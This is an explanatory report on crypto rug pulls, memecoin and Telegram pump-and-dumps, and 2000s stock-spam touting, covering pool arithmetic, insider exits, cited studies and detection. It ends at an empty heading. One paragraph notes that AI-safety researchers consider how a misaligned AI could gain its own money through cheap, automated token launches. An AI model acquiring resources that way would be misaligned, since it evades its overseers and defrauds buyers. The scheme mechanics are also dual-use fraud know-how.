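# Crypto rug pulls, pump-and-dump schemes and memecoin fraud

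## How a token gets a price and how insiders take the money

A rug pull is a fraud in which the makers of a crypto token take the buyers' money and abandon the token. In a pump-and-dump, an older scheme familiar from the stock market, operators raise an asset's price through coordinated buying or promotion, then sell to the people who follow them in. A memecoin is a token with no claimed use, whose price depends on attention to a joke, a person or an event. Memecoins suit both schemes because nobody can say what they should be worth, which makes it hard to say that a price is wrong. Following the money in either scheme requires some knowledge of how a new token can get a price within hours.

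### Tokens, exchanges and pools

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read every transaction on it, but the entries show addresses (long strings of characters) instead of people's names. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys to one or more addresses. Anyone who has an address's key can spend what the address holds, and one person can create as many addresses as they like. Much of the research on rug pulls concerns the blockchains Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH), and Solana, whose currency is SOL.

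A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written. A user runs it by sending a transaction to its address, as Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *CRPWarner*, a study of malicious token code. A token is a unit of account on a blockchain. On Ethereum, each token normally has its own smart contract, which records who owns how much; on Solana, one shared program does this for every token. Anyone can create a token. The address used to create it is called the deployer, and the creator can assign that address any number of units at the start.

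A new token is worth nothing to its holders until they have somewhere to sell it. A centralised exchange is a company that holds customers' assets, matches their orders and decides which tokens to list, so it will rarely list a token created that morning. A decentralised exchange (DEX) is a set of smart contracts on which anyone can trade or list a token without permission. Uniswap is a leading DEX on Ethereum. According to its documentation, no one can pause its core contracts or reverse a trade once the contracts are running, so a cheated buyer has no operator to complain to.

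Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of bids and offers waiting to be matched. Angeris, Kao and colleagues (2019) point out in *An analysis of Uniswap markets* that this works badly on a blockchain, where users pay for every bit of storage and computation. A typical DEX therefore has a liquidity pool for each token, which holds reserves of the token and of an established asset such as ETH. People trade with the pool, so someone can buy a new token without another person selling it.

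The deployer of a new token usually makes the first deposit in its pool and receives LP tokens in return, which let their holder withdraw a share of the pool. In Uniswap v2, the version that most academic work on rug pulls examines, holders can redeem LP tokens at any time; later versions record deposits differently. This is harmless in an established market with many depositors, but the sole depositor in a new pool can empty it and end trading there. Responsible developers therefore often lock their LP tokens in a smart contract that releases them only after a set date. *RPHunter* (2025), a paper on rug-pull detection, contrasts this practice with the unlocked pools of fraudsters.

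### The constant-product rule

The pool needs some way to quote a price without anybody's opinion, and the common one is very short. If x is the amount of ETH in the pool and y the number of tokens, a trade must leave their product unchanged:

x × y = k

The quoted price of one token is x divided by y, the ratio of ETH to tokens in the pool. A buyer puts ETH in and takes tokens out, so x rises, y falls and the next token costs more. Uniswap's second version also takes a 0.30% fee on each trade and keeps it in the pool; the arithmetic below omits this fee. Launchpads such as Pump.fun start with a bonding curve, a formula that sets a new token's price based on the amount already sold.

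Suppose a deployer creates 2,000,000 tokens, puts 1,000,000 of them in a pool with 10 ETH, and keeps the other 1,000,000. Then k is 10,000,000 and the price is 0.00001 ETH. Buyers then spend 30 ETH. The pool now holds 40 ETH, so it must hold 10,000,000 ÷ 40 = 250,000 tokens, and the buyers have the other 750,000. The quoted price is now 40 ÷ 250,000 = 0.00016 ETH, sixteen times the opening price.

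The ETH in the pool only quadrupled, but the price rose sixteenfold. Because y equals k ÷ x, the price equals x² ÷ k, so it rises with the square of the ETH in the pool. The buyers paid 0.00004 ETH per token on average. At the quoted price, now at its peak, the tokens they bought for 30 ETH are worth 120 ETH.

A memecoin an hour old trades in only one pool, so no outside market keeps its price in line. Angeris and colleagues proved that a constant-product market must closely track the price elsewhere, because traders profit from closing any gap, but their proof assumes that the token also trades in another market. Moving the price in a small pool also takes little money. In the example, spending 1 ETH at launch raises the price by 21%, while the same 1 ETH would raise it by about 0.2% in a pool with 1,000 ETH.

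### Two ways out

The deployer can now leave by either of two doors.

| Moment | ETH in pool | Tokens in pool | Quoted price (ETH) | Deployer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | – |
| After buyers spend 30 ETH | 40 | 250,000 | 0.00016 | – |
| Exit 1: withdraw the liquidity | 0 | 0 | none | 40 ETH |
| Exit 2: sell 1,000,000 held-back tokens | 8 | 1,250,000 | 0.0000064 | 32 ETH |

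In the first exit, the deployer redeems the LP tokens for everything in the pool, which is 40 ETH and 250,000 now-worthless tokens. The deployer put in 10 ETH, so the profit is 30 ETH, the same amount the buyers spent. The buyers still own their 750,000 tokens but have nowhere to sell them.

Locking the LP tokens stops the deployer from withdrawing the liquidity, but not from selling the 1,000,000 held-back tokens into the pool. After that sale, the pool contains 1,250,000 tokens and 10,000,000 ÷ 1,250,000 = 8 ETH. The other 32 ETH goes to the deployer, and the price has dropped 96%. If the buyers then sell all their tokens, they get back a total of 3 ETH of the 30 they paid, and 5 ETH stays in the pool. The deployer is 22 ETH up with those 5 still locked, and can collect them as well if the lock expires. A lock therefore reduces what the deployer can take, but a buyer who feels safe on seeing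 "liquidity locked" hasn't checked whether the deployer can sell held-back tokens.

*Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (Gafarov, 2026) generalises this bookkeeping. In a closed market, the insiders' gain, the other traders' result, the fees and whatever remains in the pool add up to zero. In the second exit, that is 22 − 27 + 0 + 5 = 0. The paper also reports a stylised simulation in which a team with 30 extra wallets launches a token, buys at once through five of them, trades through all of them as outsiders arrive, and sells first at the end. Over 10,000 runs, the team gained 29.6 SOL on average and the other traders lost 39.8, with the difference going to fees or remaining in the pool. The parameters do not come from market data, so these figures do not predict what anyone would earn, but they illustrate that the only revenue in such a token is what other people pay in. An outsider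 who sells early at a profit therefore also takes money from later buyers.

Insiders' own purchases make their profit harder for an investigator to measure. Suppose 10 of the 30 ETH came from the deployer's second wallet. The chart would be identical and the withdrawal would still yield 40 ETH, but 20 of those were the deployer's own, so the profit would be 20 ETH, not 30. Insiders can pump their own pool for little more than the fees, because they get their money back when they withdraw the liquidity. An analyst can separate outside buyers' money from the insiders' own only by working out which wallets the insiders control, and address records alone rarely settle that.

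### Market capitalisation and money

Press reports usually give the size of a memecoin as its market capitalisation, which is the quoted price times the number of tokens in existence. In the example, market capitalisation peaks at 0.00016 ETH × 2,000,000 tokens, or 320 ETH. The pool contains only 40 ETH at that point, and if every holder sold everything, they would receive a total of 35 ETH.

The gap arises because the quoted value applies the price of the next small trade to every token. At that price the deployer's 1,000,000 tokens are worth 160 ETH, but selling them brings in 32 ETH. Gafarov gives the ratio of quoted value to sale proceeds as 1 + q ÷ y, where q is the number of tokens for sale and y is the number in the pool. Here the ratio is 1 + 4 = 5. *The Homogenous Properties of Automated Market Makers* (2021) gives the same result as a shortfall from the quoted value. A sale equal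 to 1% of the pool's tokens yields about 1% less, a sale equal to the whole token reserve yields 50% less, and a sale of four times the reserve yields 80% less.

A deployer can also inflate market capitalisation without anyone spending more money, by keeping back more tokens. If the deployer had kept back 100 million tokens instead of 1 million, the same 30 ETH of buying would have produced a capitalisation of 16,160 ETH, but the pool would still hold only 40 ETH.

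*A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025) covers 17,194 tokens that appeared on Uniswap between October and December 2024. In one pool, the owner withdrew nearly all the liquidity, about 0.9 ETH, on the evening of 1 November. Sixteen minutes later, someone spent 0.05 ETH on the tiny amount of the token that remained, at a price of 426 ETH per token. The last price before the withdrawal had been under five trillionths of an ETH. A website that multiplied the new price by the token's supply would have shown an enormous market value for a token whose pool held 0.05 ETH.

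Naviglio and colleagues also simulated a trader who buys a little of each new token after its sixtieth trade and sells according to a fixed rule. The trader made a paper profit of 2,180 ETH on 140 ETH, but 2,164 ETH of that profit was in honeypot tokens, which ordinary buyers cannot sell.

People make the same error in reverse when they count losses. After the second exit, the example token's capitalisation drops from 320 ETH to about 13 ETH. A journalist could truthfully report that 307 ETH of value had vanished, even though buyers put in only 30 ETH. A directly traced loss is the money that on-chain records show moving from buyers to a scheme's operators. It is much smaller than the fall in market value, and it is the figure an investigator needs to work out what the operators earned.

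### Hard, soft, and the overlap with pump-and-dumps

Investigators commonly call rug pulls "hard" or "soft", but studies define the terms differently. Many authors distinguish them by speed. *From Viral to Void*, a 2026 analysis of rug-pull behaviour and contracts, calls a pull hard when the team takes all the funds at once, and soft when maintenance tapers off and the funds are removed gradually. Lin and colleagues object that there is no agreed threshold for speed, so the same event can be classed as either. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of Solana, classifies by technique and reserves "hard" for malicious code, which makes a liquidity withdrawal soft. *Understanding Rug Pulls* (2023), a study of NFTs (digital collectibles), also calls draining the liquidity soft.

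The most practical distinction is to call a rug pull hard if its makers do it through code or by withdrawing the liquidity, and soft if they do it by selling. A hard rug pull leaves a distinct event on the blockchain, such as a withdrawal by the deployer or a call to a function that blocks sales, while a soft one leaves only trades. *SoK* (2024), a survey of rug-pull causes, makes much the same distinction between the "simple" rug pull, where the developer empties the pool, and the "sell" rug pull.

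Insiders seem to sell their tokens more often than they withdraw liquidity. Among 93 cases that Lin and colleagues took from security firms' reports, 34 were sudden dumps, with losses of about $58.6 million, and 18 were liquidity withdrawals, with losses of about $7.8 million. Security firms tend to report larger cases. Chen and colleagues screened 100,063 tokens that were new on three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025 and labelled 76,469 of them rug pulls. In 60,402 the insiders sold, in 15,606 they withdrew liquidity, and in 461 they froze the buyers' accounts.

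Chen and colleagues call the selling type of rug pull a pump-and-dump, and for a new token the two terms overlap, because makers who promote their own coin and sell into the rise are doing both. A rug pull requires the token's makers, but anyone who buys before promoting can run a pump-and-dump, including on a token or company share that somebody else created years ago.

### What the blockchain cannot show

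Most failed tokens are not worth prosecuting, and some are not frauds. For example, someone might launch a token as a joke, a few dozen people buy it, and the creator sells once interest fades. The ledger then contains the token's creation, some purchases and a large sale by the creator. A planned theft can leave the same entries in the same order. The theft is a fraud because the seller deceived buyers, either by making a false promise or by hiding a stake while urging others to buy. Evidence of this deception is mostly in chat logs, advertisements and contracts with promoters.

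Gafarov uses the term "rug-pull-like exit" for a measured pattern of insider selling around a collapse, which by itself does not establish deception or show that the wallets had one owner. Other studies say "rug pull", although their rules cannot detect intent either. Chen and colleagues' main test for rug pulls carried out by selling is whether a token lost at least 73% of its holders. Their reviewers checked 382 labelled tokens by hand and found one mistake, a coin that its community had revived. This is good evidence that the labels fit the definition, but weaker evidence that the people behind the 76,469 labelled tokens meant to steal, because the reviewers were also mainly comparing each token's history with the definition.

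Some on-chain evidence makes fraud more likely. Chen and colleagues counted a liquidity withdrawal only if an address tied to the creator profited from it and trading then collapsed, which excludes depositors who were merely moving their money. It is also hard to explain innocently why a creator would freeze a buyer's account while continuing to sell from their own wallets. A hundred failed tokens in a row are very unlikely to be bad luck.

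### Why AI researchers look at these schemes

These schemes also interest people who study how a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might get its own money, especially since software agents began launching tokens in 2024. A launch on Solana takes seconds, costs less than $20 and involves no identity check, according to Chen and colleagues. Half of the tokens they labelled had reached the first profit-taking within about 35 minutes of creation, though their method looked mainly at the first 24 hours and so missed slower cases. Some operators used scripts to launch dozens or even hundreds of tokens in a short time, so the work needs few people. Finding buyers is harder to automate. Among the 117 rug pulls that Chen and colleagues confirmed from fraud reports, the median token had nine holders.

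## Spam e-mail that touted penny stocks, 2004–2009

Spammers had automated a large part of the pump-and-dump before memecoins existed. They or their clients acquired shares in an obscure company, sent millions of e-mails urging people to buy, and sold as the recipients' orders came in. The shares were usually penny stocks, which often cost well under a dollar and hardly traded on a normal day. A little buying could move the price, as with a token in a small liquidity pool, and a large sale with no new buyers would have sunk it.

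Most of these companies appeared on the Pink Sheets, a US quotation service for shares outside the major exchanges. *Spam Works* (Frieder and Zittrain, 2007) explains that the service suited manipulators because it set no standards for the companies it quoted and required only one registered dealer willing to post prices for a company's shares. Many of the companies also did not have to file regular financial reports, so someone who received a tout had little to check it against.

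The scheme also worked on a small scale without a spam network. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled a case against Jonathan Lebed, who bought 17% to 46% of a stock's volume for the day, sent out touts the same day, and placed orders to sell the next. From about 2002, spammers could send far more e-mail through "zombies", home computers they controlled through a virus. Stock touts were also harder to trace than other spam, because buyers used their own brokers and never contacted the spammer, whereas someone who sells a product by e-mail has to collect the customer's money.

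### What happened to the prices

Spammers do not publish their sales, but share prices are public, so economists could use event studies to measure the response to stock spam. An event study compares a share's return around an event with the return on an index or similar shares. The difference is called the abnormal return.

Böhme and Holz (2006), in *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets*, began with 391 touted stocks but found usable price data for only 111. John Levine's summary of their results, *Does pump and dump spam work?* (2006), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, gives an average abnormal return of +1.7% on the day of the spam, and −0.9%, +0.9%, −1.1% and −0.9% on the next four days. These add up to −0.3%, so a spammer had to sell quickly to profit.

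Frieder and Zittrain searched 1.8 million spam messages, most of them from a newsgroup where people worldwide reported spam. They found touts for more than 500 stocks between January 2004 and July 2005, and compared these stocks with 525 randomly chosen Pink Sheets stocks with no touts in their data. They treated the day with the most messages as the peak of each campaign. In the half of the campaigns with the most concentrated touting, buying the day before the touting began and selling on the peak day gained 4.29% on average, while buying on the peak day and selling two days after the touting ended lost 5.37%. Across all campaigns, trading volume on the peak day was 65% above the stock's own average, while the comparison stocks traded slightly below theirs.

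Two later papers found the same pattern. Hanke and Hauser (2008), in *On the effects of stock spam e-mails*, also found that the spam affected volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. They argued that spamming for several days in a row keeps buyers coming and gives the spammer longer to sell. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, studied 675 campaigns and found that dollar volume on the peak day was about three and a half times its average.

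| Study | Sample | During the spam | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhme and Holz | 111 stocks, mostly 2005 | +1.7% on the spam day | −2.0% over the next four days |
| Frieder and Zittrain | 420 heavier campaigns, 2004–2005 | +4.29% from the day before touting to the peak | −5.37% from the peak to two days after the end |
| Hanke and Hauser | 2005 | +1.9% on the spam day | −1.3% on the days after |
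| Hu and colleagues | 675 campaigns, 2004–2007 | +1.2% on the peak day | −10.7% from the peak to five days after the end |

The four studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because all but Frieder and Zittrain's used the same spam, taken from the *Stock Spam Effectiveness Monitor*, a website that Leonard Richardson ran from his own inboxes. But Frieder and Zittrain's messages came from elsewhere and showed the same rise and fall, so the pattern is probably real.

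Some price moves were also far larger than the averages of a few per cent. The average gain of 4.29% that Frieder and Zittrain found had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Shares in Apparel Manufacturing Associates closed at 6 cents on Friday 15 December 2006, after 3,500 had traded that day. Spammers touted the company over the weekend, and on Monday 484,568 shares traded and the price passed 19 cents. The price reached 45 cents two days later and was back at 10 cents by 27 December. The SEC (2007) chose this example to show how much harm spam could do, so it is much more extreme than a typical campaign.

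### What the spammers earned

None of these studies had data on who was trading. The 4.29% return is hypothetical and assumes that a spammer bought at one day's closing price and sold at another's. Frieder and Zittrain calculated that a spammer who put $1,000 into each of the 420 campaigns would have made about $18,000 over 19 months, before costs.

A spammer who had to buy the shares on the market may have earned even less. Frieder and Zittrain allowed for trading costs of up to 1%, but the average gap between the buying and selling price of the touted stocks was about 14% of the share price. A spammer who paid the full gap would have lost money on the average campaign, though one who bought patiently beforehand and then sold to eager recipients at the higher price could have avoided most of the gap.

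Many spammers, however, did not buy their shares. The small print of many e-mails stated that a third party had paid the sender in cash and shares. As long as the spam brings in enough buyers, such a sender can sell the shares even if the price never rises, and nearly all the proceeds are profit. Investigators estimated that Alan Ralsky, a Michigan spammer, and his partners earned about $3 million in the summer of 2005 alone, according to Digital Trends. The event studies, which are good evidence of what happened to buyers, are therefore poor evidence of spammers' earnings.

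How much money recipients put in is also unclear. In the most heavily touted fifth of Frieder and Zittrain's data, an average of $3,439 of a stock changed hands per day. Hu and colleagues give $217,006 for an average spam day. Their data run two years later, but that hardly seems enough to explain a sixtyfold difference. Both figures also include any trades the spammers made, even with themselves.

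It is also hard to tell how much of the price rise the e-mails caused. Spammers might have picked stocks that were already rising, or pushed prices up with their own purchases. Frieder and Zittrain partly addressed this by comparing each touted stock with a NASDAQ stock that had risen by a similar amount. The touted stocks did significantly worse afterwards, so their fall was more than the usual correction after a rise. Some buyers may also have known that the e-mail was a scam and hoped to sell to later buyers. Price data do not show which buyers believed the e-mail.

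### What limited the trade

Spam filters forced spammers to send more messages and disguise them better. Hu and colleagues describe how spammers misspelled words and sent text as pictures, changing a few pixels in each copy. But a campaign needed very few recipients to buy the stock. Frieder and Zittrain guessed that 10 million e-mails went out for China World Trade, the most aggressively touted stock in their sample, and that each buyer spent $100. On those assumptions, about 36 people per million bought the stock on the busiest day, enough to affect trading noticeably.

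Disclosure rules also did little. About 60% of the e-mails that Hu and colleagues examined disclosed a conflict of interest, usually that someone had paid for the message and planned to sell. Many people evidently bought the stocks despite these small-print disclosures. Volume rose less for stocks whose e-mails all carried the disclosure, but the difference in price was not statistically significant.

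The brokerage account was a more serious obstacle. A spammer could send e-mail from a stranger's computer, but had to sell the shares through a broker, who kept a record of the trades and was supposed to know the customer's name. The event studies lacked this kind of evidence, but an investigator with legal powers can obtain it. Some criminals broke into other people's brokerage accounts. Alperovitch, Judge and colleagues investigated these break-ins together with stock spam in *Pump-n-dump for fun & profit*. A criminal could use a stolen account to buy shares with its owner's money, but whoever sold the shares still needed somewhere to receive the proceeds.

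On 8 March 2007, in what it called Operation Spamalot, the SEC suspended trading in 35 touted companies for ten business days because the public information about them might be inadequate or inaccurate. When the suspension ended, brokers could not quote a price for a company's shares until they had complied with a rule requiring a review of its information. Brokers had not needed to do this before, and for some of these companies it would have been difficult. A spammer who had already bought the shares might therefore have been unable to sell them.

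Thomsen (2007), then the SEC's director of enforcement, told reporters in *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference* that suspending trading would make it harder for spammers to dump their stock. Varma, in *SEC wants to hurt stock spammers*, argued that the SEC's real aim was to inflict heavy losses on the spammers, which could deter them much better than warning investors. He asked what the legal and ethical justification was. His question is fair, because people who had already fallen for the spam could not sell either. A regulator cannot do the same to a token on Uniswap, where nobody can pause trading.

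### The Ralsky case

Ralsky's prosecution shows how slowly the criminal law worked. According to the Department of Justice, his group sent billions of illegal e-mails to pump up Chinese penny stocks from January 2004 to September 2005. Federal agents raided his home that September and seized computers and financial records but did not arrest him, the Taipei Times (2008) reported. He said at the time that he had gathered at least 150 million e-mail addresses. More than two years later, in January 2008, prosecutors announced a 41-count indictment of eleven people, ABC News reported in *US Indicts 11 Over Pump-and-Dump Stock Spam*.

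One of the eleven was How Wai John Hui, whom prosecutors described as the go-between for Chinese companies that wanted their shares pumped. He was also the chief executive of China World Trade, as Graham Cluley noted in *Godfather of spam jailed for four years*. That company's stock was at the top of Frieder and Zittrain's list. Because its chief executive was part of the conspiracy, the case resembles a rug pull by a token's makers more than a scheme run by outsiders.

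Ralsky pleaded guilty, and in November 2009 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 51 months in prison and his son-in-law, Scott Bradley, to 40, according to the Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Three Co-Conspirators Sentenced for Multi-Million Dollar E-Mail Stock Fraud*. Hui also got 51 months. The government had recommended up to 87 months for Ralsky but reduced this to between 35 and 43 because he cooperated, CNNMoney reported in *'Godfather of Spam' going to prison* (2009).

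### How far stock spam fell

Hu and colleagues give the best figures on the decline. Richardson's inboxes received 9,634 stock touts between January and August 2006 and 1,533 in the same months of 2007, a fall of 84%. The average number of companies touted each month dropped from 27.8 before the suspensions to 7.2 after them. The campaigns that continued seem to have worked less well. The average abnormal return on the peak day was +1.3% before March 2007 and −1.2% afterwards. However, only 35 campaigns came after the suspensions, and the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

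Hu and colleagues credit the SEC, and the timing fits. But they had no comparison group unaffected by the suspensions, so they cannot rule out other causes, such as better filters or investors learning to ignore the e-mails. The count may also be flawed. Richardson's site identified stock spam by its distinctive vocabulary, so it could have missed messages whose text was inside a picture, which Frieder and Zittrain noted had become common since 2005. Richardson told Hu and colleagues that he had not changed his method, but spammers could have started putting more of their text in pictures.

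The e-mails did not lose all their effect at once. Bouraoui (2015), in *Does 'Pump and Dump' Affect Stock Markets?*, studied 110 penny stocks between February 2006 and October 2008 and still found a rise on the first day, followed by a fall. But he pooled data from the whole period, so the earlier campaigns may account for much of the result.

Ralsky's prosecution cannot explain the drop in 2007, because he was indicted in 2008. His operation had stopped in September 2005, yet Richardson received slightly more stock spam in the first eight months of 2006 than in the same months of 2005. Other spammers evidently replaced the e-mail he had stopped sending. The prosecution may have deterred people later, but none of these studies measured that.

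By then spammers had automated the distribution. Software could send a tout to millions of addresses from other people's computers and vary the text to get past filters, at very little cost per message. They had not automated the creation of the asset, so they needed a real company with shares to sell and a dealer willing to quote them. Even the crypto pump groups that formed on Telegram and Discord from 2017 mostly picked coins that already existed. A person also still had to open a brokerage account, hold the shares in it and take out the money, and the broker's records connected that person to the trades.

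## Pump groups on Telegram and Discord, 2017–2019

From 2017, organisers ran pump-and-dumps on crypto exchanges and announced them publicly, keeping only the coin's name secret until the start. They gathered members on Telegram, a messaging app where a channel's owner can broadcast to all its subscribers, and on the chat service Discord. The plan was to buy the coin together, spread the news that its price was rising, and sell to outsiders who mistook the rise for real demand.

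This openness also helped researchers, because anyone could join a pump group and compare its announcements with an exchange's trade records. By contrast, as Li, Shin and Wang point out in *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* (2019), economists who study stock manipulation often depend on cases that regulators have investigated, which may not be typical.

### One pump, second by second

On 14 November 2018, at least four Telegram channels, the largest with 12,333 members, pumped BVB, a coin whose makers claimed to be supporters of the football club Borussia Dortmund. The coin was hardly traded, and its developers had not changed its code for over a year. Xu and Livshits (2019), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, reconstructed the event from trades on Cryptopia, a centralised exchange in New Zealand.

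Organisers know the coin in advance, so they can buy it while it is cheap. *The Doge of Wall Street* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 100 groups, found that some organisers bought gradually beforehand and others bought seconds before the announcement. Members disliked the last-second buying because the price had already risen when they learned the coin's name. A few small trades in BVB shortly before its pump may have been the organisers'.

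Organisers usually announced the time and exchange of a pump in advance so that members could move bitcoin to the exchange, then posted countdowns. They also told members to buy fast, promote the coin on social media, hold it for several minutes so that outsiders could join, and never sell below the current price. Members who followed these instructions left the best prices to those who sold first.

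The first channel named the coin, BVB, at 19:30:04 GMT, in a picture that was hard for trading bots to read. Someone bought within a second anyway, probably with a bot. The price more than tripled and peaked after 18 seconds. The slowest channel named the coin at 19:30:23, when the price was already at its peak, so people who relied on that channel had almost no chance of a profit. The price was below its opening level three and a half minutes after the start.

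Buyers initiated trades worth 1.06 BTC, about $6,000, and sellers initiated trades worth 0.58 BTC. Xu and Livshits infer that many buyers were stuck with their coins. The buyers bought from people who already had sell orders waiting, and in such a quiet market these probably included the organisers. There were only 322 trades in total, so most of the channels' members must have watched or ignored the pump.

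After a pump, organisers typically posted a review giving the starting price and the peak. A newcomer scrolling through the channel's history would see large gains that few members could have made.

### Head starts for sale

When a price peaks in 18 seconds, members who learn the coin's name a few seconds early have an advantage. La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2020) found in *Pump and Dumps in the Bitcoin Era* that some groups sold this advantage as VIP membership for 0.01 to 0.1 BTC, or about $71 to $710 in January 2020. Most groups instead gave it to members who recruited others, which rewarded them for bringing in the people who would buy from them. In Big Pump Signal, the largest group they found, members who had invited five people got the name half a second early, and those who had invited 250 got it three seconds early.

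When Big Pump Signal pumped a coin called OAX on Binance, the largest exchange that these groups used, members bought about 65 BTC worth in one second and 26 BTC worth two seconds later. La Morgia and colleagues attribute the first burst to VIPs and the second to ordinary members. Almost 10 BTC of selling coincided with the first burst, too soon for outsiders to have reacted. Much of it looked like bots making small sales, but one order of over 4 BTC sold at 41% above the starting price. The researchers think an organiser had placed that order in advance, though the public trade data cannot confirm this.

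### Why organisers chose small coins

Thinly traded coins were the easiest to pump, because buyers used up the few cheap offers on the order book and then had to pay more. La Morgia and colleagues found 343 pumps of 194 coins between July 2017 and January 2019. Of the 143 coins that a major price-tracking site still listed, 100 had a market capitalisation below $20 million, including 34 below $1 million.

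Centralised exchanges listed many such coins and had many other customers who might notice a price rise. But the exchanges with the most customers also tended to list larger coins, whose prices were harder to move. The median market capitalisation of a pumped coin was about $25.6 million on Binance and $144,000 on Cryptopia. Pumps on Binance drew far more trading but raised prices less. At the other extreme, a group called AltTheWay had over 7,000 members and ran 89 pumps on the exchange Yobit, with an average trading volume of $700.

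### How many pumps, and how much money

Counts of pumps vary widely because researchers defined a pump differently. Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues (2019), in *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump*, joined all the groups they considered relevant and identified nearly 5,000 pumps, but these included suspected pumps in which nobody had announced a coin. Xu and Livshits counted only pumps with a countdown and an announcement, and found 412. Dhawan and Putniņš (2023), in *A New Wolf in Town*, found 355. Kamps and Kleinberg, in *To the moon* (2018), searched price and volume data for sudden jumps, but had no list of confirmed pumps to check their results against.

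| Study | Period | Pumps | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shin and Wang | May 2017 – August 2018 | announced pumps on three exchanges | prices and volume rise, then quickly reverse |
| La Morgia and colleagues | July 2017 – January 2019 | 343 | trading data can reveal a pump within 25 seconds |
| Hamrick and colleagues | January – July 2018 | nearly 5,000, some only suspected | pumps of small, obscure coins succeed more often |
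| Kamps and Kleinberg | April – May 2018 | unconfirmed price jumps | criteria for flagging suspicious trading |
| Xu and Livshits | June 2018 – February 2019 | 412 | trading before a pump can give away the coin |
| Dhawan and Putniņš | six months | 355 | people join despite negative expected returns |

Dhawan and Putniņš report that pumps distorted prices by 65% on average. Volume rose to 13.5 times its average, according to *A New Wolf in Town*, Alpha Architect's summary of their paper. Gafarov (2026) notes in *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* that Hamrick and colleagues found only modest short-term gains, which shrank over their sample. Hamrick and colleagues used a broader definition of a pump, which may explain some of the difference.

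In Xu and Livshits's sample, the pumped coins had a total trading volume of 8,793 BTC, about $50 million, in the hours around the pumps, nine times their volume beforehand. But volume greatly overstates what anyone earned, because the same coins can change hands many times. Xu and Livshits estimate that organisers made 199.52 BTC, about $1.1 million, from the 348 pumps with usable price data.

| Exchange | Pumps | Organisers' profit (BTC) | Profit per pump (BTC) | Return |
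|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 51 | 148.97 | 2.92 | 15% |
| Bittrex | 15 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 7% |
| Cryptopia | 180 | 44.09 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Yobit | 102 | 5.54 | 0.05 | 52% |
| All | 348 | 199.52 | 0.57 | 18% |

A pump on Binance earned its organisers about $17,000 on average, and one on Yobit about $300. These estimates are rough because the trade data did not identify traders. Xu and Livshits assumed that organisers bought at the price just before the pump and supplied all the coins that others bought as the price rose. The estimates are too low if organisers bought earlier for less, and too high if bots or existing holders also sold, as some apparently did in the OAX pump.

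### Predicting and detecting pumps

Organisers' early purchases can reveal which coin they plan to pump. Xu and Livshits trained a model to predict which of about 300 coins on Cryptopia a group would pump, using data from up to an hour before the announcement. The coin's market capitalisation and its return in the final hour were the most useful predictors. In a test on 60 later pumps, the model correctly identified nine of the coins, missed the other 51 and made no false predictions.

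Buying those nine coins in advance would have returned 60% in two and a half months, by their calculation, assuming the trader could sell at half of each pump's maximum gain. But the trader would have put 0.11 to 0.24 BTC into each coin, while buyers initiated only 0.37 BTC of trades in an average Cryptopia pump. Trades that large would have pushed up the price when buying and used up much of the demand when selling, so the real return would probably have been lower.

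La Morgia and colleagues instead tried to detect pumps after they had started. They looked for a sudden burst of orders to buy immediately at any price, which patient investors rarely place. In a test on 104 Binance pumps, their detector caught 91% of the pumps, and 93% of its alarms were correct. On the same data, the strictest version of Kamps and Kleinberg's method caught 75% of the pumps, and 50% of its alarms were correct. It took half an hour on average to raise an alarm because it used hourly prices. The comparison somewhat favours the newer detector because it had learned from other pumps in the same dataset.

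Those accuracy figures cover only the day of each pump and the days on either side. On the remaining days, the detector raised 29 more alarms that La Morgia and colleagues could not link to any announcement. They believe virtually all were real pumps whose organisers had deleted the evidence or used private groups. If all 29 were false, only about 73% of the detector's alarms would have been correct. The detector works in 25-second steps, and BVB's price peaked in 18 seconds. It could still warn outsiders or help an exchange to halt trading, but its alarm would often come too late for someone who had bought at the announcement.

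### Why people joined

Members of a pump group knew that the price rise would be artificial and brief, whereas someone who received stock spam might have believed that the sender had a good tip. One trader's gain in a pump is another's loss, and organisers have the best chance of selling high, so everyone else should expect to lose on average. Dhawan and Putniņš call it a puzzle that people join anyway, and offer two explanations. People who like gambling accept a likely loss for a small chance of a large gain, while overconfident people think they can sell faster than the rest. A third possibility is that newcomers who had seen only the organisers' reviews badly misjudged the odds.

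In *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) measured buyers' gains and losses in 1,048 later pumps on decentralised exchanges, where each address's trades are public. Of the addresses that bought after a pump started, 13.4% made an average of $351, and the other 86.6% lost an average of $138. The average result was a loss of about $73 per address, but the chance of a fairly large win could appeal to a gambler or to someone who expects to be among the fastest. These figures include outsiders who had never heard of the group.

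People's responses to losses should help separate the explanations. Someone who merely misjudged the odds should stop after a few losses, but a gambler may keep playing, and so may an overconfident trader who blames bad luck. Dhawan and Putniņš report strong support for both gambling and overconfidence. *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (2025), the later version of Li, Shin and Wang's paper, uses data on individual wallets, which suit this question better than prices do. It reports behaviour consistent with both motives, and also with naive reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever worked last time without asking whether it was luck.

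Some evidence also suggests that people joined pumps out of ignorance. Of 315 pump channels that Xu and Livshits could still open, 168 had been inactive for a month. They suggest that members left after losing money a few times and that organisers then opened new channels to attract inexperienced people. But cautious organisers may have deleted their messages, which would make an active channel look abandoned. Some people may also both like to gamble and be wrong about the odds.

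### What exchanges did

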